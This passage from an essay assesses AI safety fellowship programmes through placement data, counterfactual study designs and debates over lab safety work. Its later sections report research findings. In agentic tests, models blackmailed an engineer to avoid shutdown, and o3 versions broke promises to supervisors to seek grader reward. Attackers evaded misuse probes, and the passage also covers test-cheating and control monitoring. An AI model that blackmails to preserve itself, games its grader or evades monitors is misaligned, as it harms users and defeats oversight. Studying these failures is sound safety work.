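Other outcomes, such as publication, also take time. In the 2025 survey, 40% of respondents from the summer 2025 cohort and 33% of those from its extension had published something since starting MATS, compared with 64% to 100% in earlier cohorts. The groups are small and the respondents selected themselves, but we would expect newer cohorts to have published less even if they were equally good.

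Counting everyone the same number of months after they finish is fairer than counting them all on one date, because even members of the same cohort can finish at different times. The spring 2024 extension officially ran from April to July, for example, but MATS let fellows start later. A follow-up in December would have reached some of them after less than five months of job-hunting.

Later job changes are a bigger gap in the published record. An alumnus might join a lab's safety team, move to its pretraining team after 18 months and start a company a year after that. A single survey would record only one of those jobs. To measure retention, a programme has to count how many of the people who had a safety role one year after finishing still have one at two and three years. The placement rate can stay the same while retention is poor, because people who enter safety work late can replace those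 who leave.

No programme appears to have published retention at one, two and three years. MATS is well placed to do so because it already has career data on its alumni over time, which it used for its 8:1 ratio. All four cohorts in the 2024 survey had finished the main programme by the end of summer 2023, more than three years ago. MATS could look up all 157 or so people in those cohorts, including the 85 who never replied to the survey, and publish the results for each year.

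Programmes in other fields do follow people for this long. Generation, a job-training organisation, tracks its graduates for up to five years, partly through an annual survey. More than 4,000 people in 14 countries answered its fifth survey. The average response rate was 41%, up from 27% in 2023, and it was close to 60% in India and Kenya. MATS's 46% in 2024 was therefore respectable. Its 2025 survey probably had a lower response rate, since the 123 replies amount to 28% if MATS sent it to all 446 or so alumni.

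### A model placement table

The table below shows what a programme could publish, using an invented cohort of 60 people. Every column adds up to 60 because everyone is counted.

| | One year after finishing | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety role at a frontier lab | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| Safety role elsewhere | 22 | 24 | 22 |
| Capabilities role at a frontier lab | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Capabilities role elsewhere | 1 | 2 | 3 |
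| Mixed role | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Security role | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Policy or field-building | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Independent safety research | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Studying or in another programme | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Other work, or no job | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Unknown | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Share in safety roles, lowest to highest** | 53–58% | 62–67% | 60–67% |
| **Still in a safety role, of the 32 who had one at one year** | 32 | 28 | 25 |

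The lowest share assumes that none of the people whose roles are unknown work in safety, and the highest assumes that they all do. The share changes little between the second year and the third. But by the third year, seven of the original 32 are no longer known to be in safety roles, and 11 people who weren't in safety roles at the one-year mark now are. Capabilities roles rose from two to six over the same period. A funder who saw only the safety share would miss both changes.

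The programme would need to publish some details alongside the table:

- the dates on which it collected the information, and whether it counted people on extensions
- how many entries came from a survey, from public profiles or from someone who knows the person, with the response rate for the survey
- who coded the jobs, and how often the coders disagreed
- where the people who left safety roles went
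- the number of people at each named lab, split by task

The last item could identify individuals if only one or two people from a cohort work at a lab. A programme could avoid this by combining several cohorts, as long as it compared people at the same number of years after finishing.

Recording which other safety programmes each person attended would also help funders avoid counting the same job twice when they combine several programmes' tables.

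## Estimating what a programme changed

Even a complete placement table would show only where alumni ended up. Some of them would have found similar jobs without the programme, and some employers would otherwise have hired someone just as good. Thomas-Walters, whose audit of 17 programmes supplied several of the placement rates above, argued that a placement helps the field grow only when neither is the case.

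Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 alumni work in safety 18 months after they applied. The programme also looks up 100 rejected applicants who scored just below its cutoff, and finds that 60 of them work in safety too. That leaves 20 extra people in safety jobs. If employers could have filled half of those 20 jobs with someone equally good, the programme has added ten people to the field. If 80 of the rejected applicants had also been working in safety, the programme's placement rate would still be 80%, but its estimated gain would be zero.

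The gain could be zero because alumni and near-miss applicants often compete for the same jobs. Suppose there are exactly 140 openings for these 200 people, and each group would have taken 70 without the programme. Because employers like to see the fellowship on a CV, alumni take 80 and near-miss applicants take 60. The gap is still 20, but the number of people working in safety hasn't changed.

The programme's effect also depends on what the rejected candidate does next. If they take another safety job that would have stayed vacant, the field still gains a researcher. If they go back to an ordinary technology company, the field gains only the difference in quality between the two candidates.

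Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes had published anything on whether employers had other good candidates. She found only one organisation that came close, 80,000 Hours, which noted that 15 of its headhunting placements were people the employer hadn't otherwise been considering. She suggested asking hiring managers, at the time of each hire, who else reached the final round and what they would have done without the person they chose.

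Junior researchers have probably become easier to replace. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's shortages, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026, according to Thomas-Walters. Kidd estimates that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. Some fellows attend several programmes, but the supply is still large for a field that is mainly short of senior people.

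### Replaceability at frontier labs

Replaceability is how well the next-best candidate would have done a job compared with the person hired. It is probably high at the frontier labs, which pay well and attract many applicants. Suppose a lab has one opening on its safety team and five finalists of about the same ability. A programme that trained the person hired has changed who does the work but has barely changed how much gets done. If that person is 10% better than the runner-up, the programme's contribution is roughly 10% of the value of the job.

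The same discount for replaceability applies to capabilities jobs. A graduate who joins a team that speeds up training runs probably takes a place that another strong engineer would have filled, so the harm is also smaller than the full effect of the job. It would be unfair for a defender of the programmes to discount only the capabilities hires, or for a critic to discount only the safety hires.

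But the discounts needn't be equal. Capabilities teams can recruit from the whole machine-learning industry, while safety teams often want experience in a much smaller field, which would make the capabilities hires more replaceable. The discount also depends on how a lab sets its headcount. An alumnus who joins a team with a fixed number of places displaces another candidate, whereas one who joins a team that hires everyone above a certain standard makes the team larger, for better or worse.

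No lab seems to have published the figures that would settle this, such as how often a hiring search fails or how close the second-choice candidate came to the first. Because employers trust their own experience of a candidate most, a fellow they have already supervised may be hard to replace, even if equally able strangers have applied.

### What the programmes have published

Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and attended none of the programmes she audited. She used AI to search for the programmes' claims, then checked every figure against the live page.

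| What the programme has published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome, including overheads | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

Every programme that mentioned its counterfactual impact relied on participants' own opinions of what would have happened otherwise. In MATS's 2024 survey, one of the fuller examples, 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" is a weak claim. The most common kind of publication was also a post on the forum LessWrong, which makes the figure harder still to interpret. Only 10% said the programme had brought their publication forward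 by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

Some individual answers are more persuasive. One respondent told MATS that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without the programme. Kidd has since attributed the remark to Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's founder. Another alumnus said that without MATS they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research, but was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

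In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have attended without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thought this was possibly the most important finding in the report, because people that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. MATS may have measured how well it selects people and presented that as the effect of training them. The worry is reasonable, but the survey answer doesn't prove it, because someone might attend unpaid if they couldn't get the same mentoring elsewhere.

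Before-and-after figures have a similar weakness. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* reported that the share of participants working on AI safety rose from 5% at the start of the course to 37%. But people who apply for such a course are already interested in the subject, and many would have moved towards it anyway. The course cost about £440 a student, so each extra person working on AI safety cost about £1,400 if the course caused the whole rise, or about £14,000 if it caused a tenth of it. BlueDot received 450 applications and made 342 offers, so it could have followed the other 108 applicants as a rough comparison group.

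A comparison group can greatly change the estimate of a programme's effect, as a career programme outside the audit shows. Impact Academy found that 92% of the fellows in its Future Academy said they had changed their careers in ways they thought would do more good. In the control group, 71% said the same. The programme's effect was therefore closer to 21 percentage points than 92, assuming the two groups were alike at the start.

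The audit prompted ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps, to publish an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. According to ML4Good, the assessment includes the survey's response rate, an attempt to estimate outcomes for people who didn't reply, and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before running the bootcamps. It had no comparison group, but said it would aim to follow up applicants rejected from its next cohort.

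Funders may know more than the public does. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but hadn't published the investigations. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a member of the funder's staff wrote that its surveys and conversations suggest past capacity building had large and predictable effects on people now in the field. Outsiders can't check how the funder accounted for what would have happened otherwise, and its staff are judging a strategy they chose.

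### AI Safety Camp's outside assessment

AI Safety Camp is the only one of the 17 programmes that has commissioned an external assessment and published it in full. Thomas-Walters noticed that the camp was also one of the poorest programmes, and that the best-funded organisations tended to share the fewest details. According to Kidd, the camp had struggled to raise money and needed the evidence, while richer programmes had little reason to pay for an outside study.

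Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* tried to count the people who became safety researchers because of the camp. Of the 101 participants it tracked from three online camps, 21 had published nothing on AI beforehand but did so afterwards, not counting work that came out of the camp project itself. Excluding people who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight who had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

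The firm also surveyed participants from all the camps, and 24 of 249 replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. The costs below use Arb's assumptions of 100 participants and $60,000 to $300,000 in spending a year.

| How the estimate treats the evidence | New researchers | Cost per new researcher |
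|---|---|---|
| Everyone who first published after the camp (21 of 101) | 20.8% | $2,900–$14,000 |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal (4 of 24) | 16.7% | $3,600–$18,000 |
| First-time authors without earlier research experience (8 of 101) | 7.9% | $7,600–$38,000 |
| Survey answers, assuming nobody else changed course (4 of 249) | 1.6% | $37,000–$187,000 |

Arb Research thought 7.9% was the most reasonable of these figures and settled on a range of 5–10%, with 70% confidence. That gave a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher, with middle estimates of $12,000 to $30,000. AI Safety Camp quoted only the middle range in its funding appeal, as a preliminary result.

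The 7.9% depends on the assessors' judgement of eight careers. They had no comparison group, and they acknowledged that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety and may not have needed the camp. Holton and Yagudin also disclosed that Arb's directors had attended the camp and had friends in the community, and that the organisers could comment on a draft, although Holton investigated independently. Still, readers can see how each assumption changes the estimate, which they can't do with a placement rate.

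Arb also considered what a new researcher is worth to a donor. If a company or government pays the researcher's later salary, the donor pays only for the start of the career and gets the later work free. Frontier labs can easily afford those salaries, which seems to favour programmes whose alumni join them, but the donor gains little if the lab would otherwise have hired someone equally good.

### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

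Thomas-Walters proposed that programmes use a regression discontinuity design. This method compares people who scored just above a cutoff with people who scored just below it, on the theory that they were nearly alike until the programme admitted one group and rejected the other. Economists have already applied it to early-career research grants and start-up accelerators. For a safety programme it would work like this:

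1. Define success before looking at the data. Thomas-Walters suggested full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publication as a secondary outcome.
2. Retrieve the applicants' scores and the cutoff from the programme's records.
3. Find out what people on both sides of the cutoff are doing now. Public profiles and conference proceedings should be enough for most of them, so the study doesn't need a survey.
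4. Plot the share who succeeded against the application score, and fit one line below the cutoff and another above it.
5. Measure the vertical gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

A hypothetical programme admits every applicant who scores 70 or more. The share of applicants working in safety afterwards rises slowly from 50% among those who scored 60 to 60% among those just short of 70. It jumps to 72% at the cutoff, then rises slowly again. The 12-point jump is the estimated effect of admission. Comparing everyone admitted with everyone rejected would give a much bigger number, because it would also include the effect of differences in ability.

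The method requires that score differences of a few points around the cutoff barely predict who is better, and there is some evidence for this. Thomas-Walters cites data from LawrenceC, a forum user who collected one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers, made at two points in time. The two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". MATS found that application data explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. That probably understates how useful the applications were, since MATS could check only the applicants it admitted.

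Many applicants rejected by one programme go on to another, so a study comparing MATS participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would partly compare MATS with LASR Labs or Pivotal. A small difference between the groups could mean that MATS does little, or that the other programmes help about as much. The result would still be useful to a funder deciding where to put the next grant, but it wouldn't show what would happen if all the programmes closed.

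The same comparison would help with the argument about capabilities work. MATS's 8:1 ratio implies that roughly a tenth of its alumni have capabilities roles. If a fifth of near-miss applicants have such roles, the programme may be keeping people out of that work. If only 3% do, it may be supplying capabilities teams with staff they wouldn't otherwise have had.

Many programmes are too small to do this alone. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a simple comparison needs about 80 people in each group to distinguish a rate of 80% from one of 60%. It needs about 290 to distinguish 80% from 70%, and about 1,100 to distinguish 80% from 75%. A regression discontinuity needs several times as many, because it also has to estimate how outcomes rise with the score. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, so Thomas-Walters recommended pooling data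 from several programmes. If that weren't possible, she would simply compare admitted applicants with near-misses.

MATS could attempt the simple comparison on its own. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and it made about 120 offers and put about 63 others on a waiting list. Those groups are just large enough to detect a difference between 80% and 60%, although MATS would have to allow for anyone who later got a place from the waiting list. That cohort's 18-month outcomes won't be available until late 2027, but MATS could get an answer sooner from earlier cohorts.

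ML4Good could do this too. It runs around 12 bootcamps a year, and for each one it interviews about 40 candidates and accepts about 20. In a year it would therefore have some 240 participants and 240 people it interviewed but did not accept.

A small study may find no clear effect even if the programme worked, so its researchers should state in advance the smallest difference it could detect. Commenters on the audit also recommended publishing the analysis plan before anyone sees the data, and having someone classify the jobs without knowing who attended. Applicants gave their details for an admission decision, so a programme would need new consent or a documented legal basis to use those details in research.

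No programme appears to have begun such a study since the audit. ML4Good's plan to follow up rejected applicants comes closest. MATS hasn't said whether its updated impact analysis will include a comparison group. Kairos, which runs SPAR, is building a database of programme participants and job applicants who agree to share their information, which could make a pooled study much easier.

### Objections from the programmes

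Kidd objected that the audit tested MATS against the wrong goal. MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and many of them might have got there eventually without it. Kidd argued that training a researcher takes a long time, many drop out, and the work often requires an apprenticeship with one of a few mentors. In his view, the realistic alternative to MATS is a junior researcher who applies for a grant, moves to a research hub and hopes that a mentor answers their emails.

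Thomas-Walters replied that speed can be measured by comparing how long admitted and near-miss applicants take to find their first safety role. A single check at 18 months can't distinguish a faster start from a lasting change. If 80 alumni and 60 near-miss applicants work in safety at 18 months, but 80 of each do a year later, the programme helped 20 people start sooner but added no one permanently. Those extra months of work are valuable, especially to someone who expects the crucial period for AI to be short.

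Kidd also pointed out that people with a better option would take it. MATS pays less than a full-time job at a safety organisation and carries less prestige, so its fellows presumably didn't have such an offer when they joined. This is good evidence that they weren't ready to be hired that month, but much weaker evidence of where they would have been a year later without the programme.

Another objection is that a few exceptional people produce most of a programme's impact. A commenter who works with ML4Good guessed that the top three participants in a bootcamp of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A near-miss study would not measure the programme's effect on them, because nobody just below the cutoff is comparable. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

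She may be right about their chances, but even a slight increase in an exceptional person's chances can matter more than bringing a typical participant into the field. Suppose one person accounts for half the impact of a cohort of 60. If the programme makes that person ten percentage points more likely to enter the field, the gain equals 5% of the cohort's total impact, about as much as bringing in six other participants who would have stayed out without it. A near-miss study can help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60. To decide whether the programme should exist, the funder also needs detailed histories of the few most successful alumni, checked with co-founders, mentors and employers who knew them at the time.

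MATS also has a practical difficulty, because mentors choose the fellows and no single score decides who gets in. In summer 2026 it did apply a firm cutoff, giving applicants for empirical research a composite score and letting roughly the top 600 apply to particular streams. But mentors almost never ranked the applicants who barely passed, so people on both sides of the cutoff had almost no chance of a place. MATS would do better to compare the last people each stream accepted with the first it rejected.

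Kidd also argued that time is short. He expects AI that can match people at most kinds of work within a few years, and thinks every cohort matters. That is a serious argument against any study that would disrupt the programme, but looking up past applicants would take a few weeks of an analyst's time and would not affect the current fellows.

Some benefits wouldn't appear in a comparison of careers. Selection by a respected programme helps employers decide whom to interview, which saves them money even if every alumnus would have found a job anyway. Thomas-Walters agreed, and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. If screening is most of the value, a shared test or a short work trial might provide it for much less than a fellowship.

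In a comment on *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, a 2025 forum post, tlevin argued that the best measure of a talent programme is where people work shortly afterwards, combined with a subjective assessment of how good they are. They were defending Horizon, a fellowship that the audit also covers, against a critic who had looked at its fellows' public output. Early placements are probably a better guide than public output for people whose work is mostly private, but they still need a comparison group.

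### Whether to randomise a cohort

One commenter on the audit, who compared the field's standards with those of global health, agreed that a near-miss study would be a big improvement but still considered it fairly weak evidence. A programme could examine its own data privately and publish only flattering results. The commenter wanted MATS to run one application round in which it chose at random among the best candidates, then follow those accepted and those rejected for several years. Any lasting difference between the groups would be due to the programme or to chance, and a large enough sample would make chance an unlikely explanation. Such a trial could also show whether MATS leads to better jobs or just more of them, and whether it keeps people out of capabilities work.

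Kidd doubted that the trial's findings would justify its drawbacks. MATS's mentors are volunteers, good ones are scarcer than good fellows, and the best want to work only with the strongest applicants. He feared that even slightly weaker fellows would waste the time of the most valuable mentors, and that MATS would have to wait 6 to 18 months to learn anything. He also made a case for the trial, arguing that MATS might be choosing fellows badly without knowing it and that solid evidence might persuade mentors to choose differently.

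Others worried that a lottery would be unfair to a top candidate who lost. A defender of the idea replied that rankings among the best applicants are mostly noise, so a lottery that MATS announced in advance could be fairer than a ranking that looks more precise than it is. The losers could receive a certificate saying that they had qualified.

Kidd's objection is strongest against a lottery that assigns fellows to mentors who don't want them. MATS could avoid this by asking willing mentors to name two people they would be equally happy to supervise, then picking one by coin toss. About 80 pairs, collected over several cohorts, would be enough to detect a difference between 80% and 60%.

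## Safety research inside frontier labs, and whether it speeds up AI

Even a perfect trial would show only that a programme had put more people on the labs' safety teams. Whether that is good depends on what those teams achieve. Defenders of lab jobs say some of the most valuable safety research can only happen inside a lab, but critics say much of the safety research done there helps the lab sell its models and build stronger ones.

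### What researchers gain by joining a lab

The main attraction of doing safety research at a frontier lab is access. Researchers there can study a model before its release, examine its training data and train altered versions of it, with far more compute than most universities or non-profits can afford. Outsiders usually have to work with finished products through a public interface, or with models whose weights the developer has published.

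Some safety jobs hardly exist outside frontier labs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith described taking a job helping to design Claude's character, including the written "constitution" that sets out how the model should behave. Outsiders can comment on that document, but Anthropic decides what goes into it and how to train the model on it. Carlsmith also gave a good reason to doubt the value of the work, which is that most of the risk may come from models that disobey their constitution, and better wording might do little about those models.

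Interpretability depends less on access, as Kidd pointed out, but for a long time few employers outside the labs hired people to work on it. In MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, 44% of fellows worked on interpretability. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had two of the leading teams, and the main alternatives were Apollo Research and some university groups. Those fellows may have been interested in the labs more because the jobs were there than because they needed access to secret models. People who tested models for dangerous abilities had more choice, since METR and government institutes also employed them.

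Defenders also say that labs are the best place for new researchers to build their skills, especially in engineering, because so many skilled people work there. Critics reply that new staff get little mentoring, and that labs hire so selectively that anyone who gets an offer can already do good research elsewhere. Nobody seems to have compared researchers who joined a lab with equally strong ones who didn't, so the defenders' claim rests on personal experience.

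Another argument is that whichever company builds the most powerful systems will need an excellent safety team when it does. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's team working on the safety of advanced AI, told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in December 2025 that company safety teams probably do more than anyone else to determine the technical safety of AI systems. Shah has an obvious interest in that view, but it is hard to see who else could change how a company trains its models. The argument assumes that managers listen to the team, and it supports having a good team more than enlarging one that is already large.

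None of this justifies taking a job on a capabilities team. Some lab employees who defend MATS fellows' interest in lab jobs say they mean jobs on alignment teams and similar groups, and agree that it would be bad if the fellows were joining capabilities teams.

### How safety research could speed up AI

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), Remmelt Ellen argued that such research does more harm than good even when the researcher never works on capabilities. Methods for inspecting and aligning a model also help engineers turn it into a product. A report on a dangerous ability can give colleagues the idea of building it. Visible safety work also helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win customers. Ellen called this safety-washing, which means using safety work to make a company look more careful than it is.

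Other critics worry that labs have more reason to fund safety research that helps them release the next model than research that might show they should stop. Research on supervising systems as capable as human experts, for example, makes it easier to justify building them. Interpretability research may also suggest ways to make models more efficient. If a safety team finds something important, a confidentiality agreement may prevent its members from taking it elsewhere.

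Shah's account of his field gives the critics some support. He thinks researchers can make progress by finding what goes wrong with current models, forecasting the problems of the next few, and fixing them with fairly normal machine-learning research. He said this looks very similar to capabilities research, and drew the hopeful conclusion that AI systems able to speed up capabilities research should speed up safety research too. But if the two are that similar, a lab can also reuse many of the safety team's tools and findings to improve its products.

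One person who replied to Ellen argued that if someone concerned about safety turned down a lab job, someone less concerned would take it and the safety-washing would continue. But being replaceable also reduces the good that a person would do by taking the job. 80,000 Hours also disagreed with Ellen, saying that working at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some of its readers.

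Carlsmith answered critics who would rather slow AI down than work on making it safe. He agreed that restraint is extremely important, but pointed out that most plans for slowing AI are meant to buy time for safety research, which somebody has to do. This is a good reason to fund safety research, but it supports doing that research at a lab only if the lab offers something that other places can't.

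### What happened with human feedback

The best-known example of safety research with commercial effects is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. By then his team had refined it enough that it seemed ready for products. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

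Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended the work. He had always expected simple versions to have problems, because people struggle to judge the consequences of what an AI system does, and because a system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. But he argued that few researchers would take those problems seriously while they thought training on human judgements was impractical, and that building the simple version would let them study its failures directly. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also use many of the same components.

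Christiano didn't think RLHF had sped up AI much. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, he said, and commercial teams would have developed RLHF themselves as it became more valuable. He also thought holding it back could backfire, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more suddenly, leaving less time to study systems that were close to dangerous.

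Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was baffled by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He considered RLHF the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. He guessed that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have.

Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that was easy for anyone to try, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He cited comparisons between two earlier OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and the other with a simpler method, which suggested that RLHF brought a real but modest improvement. Habryka countered with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also called Sydney, which an outside observer had guessed was trained without RLHF.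 It behaved so badly that Habryka described it as "economically unviable". Both comparisons are weak evidence, because the two OpenAI models may have differed in other ways and Microsoft may have used RLHF after all.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. In the comments on Christiano's post, Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so his $10 billion came to 2–5% of it. Christiano was happy to accept an increase of that size, which he thought might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated overall that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the $10 billion did three to five times as much harm per dollar as average AI spending, because more of it went directly towards building very powerful systems. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives about 3 to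 10 weeks, without counting Habryka's further worry that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

Christiano made a "wild guess" that his work at OpenAI, on early language models as well as RLHF, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was there and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days, but they are one person's estimates of the harm done by his own work.

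Habryka also accused RLHF's defenders of inconsistency. He said they claimed the research might not happen without them when explaining its value, but claimed others would have done it anyway when critics raised the harm. Another commenter argued that Christiano's work had either made no difference, because others would have done it anyway, or done harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, has real effects, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right that the work could have been worthwhile despite speeding up AI. But if his work brought RLHF forward by a year, that year counts towards both the benefit and the harm.

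The episode shows that safety research can have a large commercial effect that its developers don't expect, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a typical hire. If one of RLHF's main developers brought powerful AI forward by days, most new safety researchers probably do so by much less. Most of the danger comes from the few projects that remove an obstacle to selling AI, and a graduate choosing a team can at least ask whether its next project is likely to be one of them.

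### Two cases where research changed a product

RLHF also had gaps that mattered once people used models as agents, which take actions with software tools. In 2025 Anthropic tested models in fictional scenarios where they could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test.

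The longer version of *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary conversations without tool use. In unfamiliar situations, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from the internet about how AI characters behave in dramatic stories.

The researchers tried the obvious fix of training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios very similar to the tests. Its rate of bad behaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which a human user faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked at least as well. This result was more encouraging because the model had learned from situations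 quite unlike the tests.

The perfect scores should be interpreted cautiously, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did. The later models had no such training, so they are better evidence that the new methods work. Anthropic also acknowledges that its checks can't rule out a model choosing to do something catastrophic.

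Outsiders could have discovered the blackmail, since the same scenarios also led other companies' models to blackmail, but they couldn't have traced it to Claude's training data or changed how Anthropic trained the next model. The fix presumably helps Anthropic's sales, because few businesses would give an agent access to their email if it might blackmail them. Critics can fairly call it another case of safety research making a product more useful, but it also removed a dangerous behaviour from models that people use.

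Google DeepMind's work on misuse is a clearer example. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) is about detecting users who ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Using another language model to check every request is expensive. A probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than that model because it is a small classifier that uses the internal signals Gemini already produces while processing a request.

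Earlier probes failed to detect harmful requests that attackers hid in very long prompts. One simple design missed 99% of these attacks, while the design the researchers selected missed 3%. Sending a language model the roughly 8% of requests that were hardest for the probe to classify produced fewer errors than using either one alone, although the margins of error were wide. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. Determined attackers could still evade the selected probe, which missed 42% of attacks that another AI had rewritten as stories.

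The researchers needed access to Gemini's internal signals, and they used real user traffic, with personal information removed, to check that the probe wouldn't flag ordinary requests. Monitoring that takes little compute may make a company more willing to release a powerful model, but it doesn't make the model more capable. It speeds up AI much less than RLHF does.

Such changes are slow because a model must meet so many requirements. Shah guessed that Gemini has about a hundred, such as speed and the ability to speak many languages, and a safety improvement can unexpectedly make the model worse on any of them. His team has plenty of ideas but can implement only a few at a time. It increasingly wants people who will get an obvious improvement into the product, which takes more software engineering and less original research. A fellowship that ends with a research paper may not be the best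 preparation for that job.

### How much of the research needs a lab job

Researchers with ties to a lab don't always use resources that only the lab has. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do alignment research themselves. Chen was in Anthropic's fellowship and Kirchner worked at the company, but most of the experiments used open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards.

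The researchers chose ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and also worked on a test the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

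The study also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. The agents had an advantage, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning scores was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. A junior researcher whose main skill is improving scores on established safety tests may soon have little to add, whether in a lab or elsewhere.

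An outside group with a modest budget could have run those experiments. Only a smaller study in the same paper needed Anthropic's private models. In that study, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. The study is valuable evidence about whether one AI can align a stronger successor. It also comes closest to what critics fear, because a lab could probably use a similar setup to improve any ability it can measure.

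Outsiders can sometimes study a lab's private models without working there. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines whether training teaches models to seek reward from their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that does it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

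The researchers therefore trained copies of a model on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and others learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted the task done, but 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted than the early version's did. Separate tests of coding style also showed this dependence increasing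 overall, although the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tasks.

The team had first checked its method on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that anyone could use, but only OpenAI could supply the saved versions of o3. Apollo's researchers studied those versions through a partnership, so they needed OpenAI's consent but didn't have to join the company.

Labs also get useful ideas from outside. When Shah was asked which external research had helped Google DeepMind most, he chose Redwood Research's work on control, which distinguishes models that a company can trust from those it can't and tests ways of monitoring the untrusted ones. He expects Google DeepMind to use arguments based on control, in the medium term, to show that a misaligned Gemini couldn't do serious harm when used internally.

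Fellows can contribute before they have a job. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed inoculation prompting, a technique that makes a model less likely to pick up a bad habit from flawed training data. For example, if the data contain code that cheats on tests, the researchers add an instruction to cheat, so that the model is less likely to learn to cheat when nobody asks it to. The 11 authors included five people at MATS, two in Anthropic's fellowship and two Anthropic staff.

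The need for a lab therefore varies by the type of research:

| Type of research | What outsiders can do | What they need from a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and new alignment methods | Develop and test ideas on open models | A check that the results hold for the newest models |
| Tests for dangerous behaviour | Test released models | Early access, and versions without the usual safeguards |
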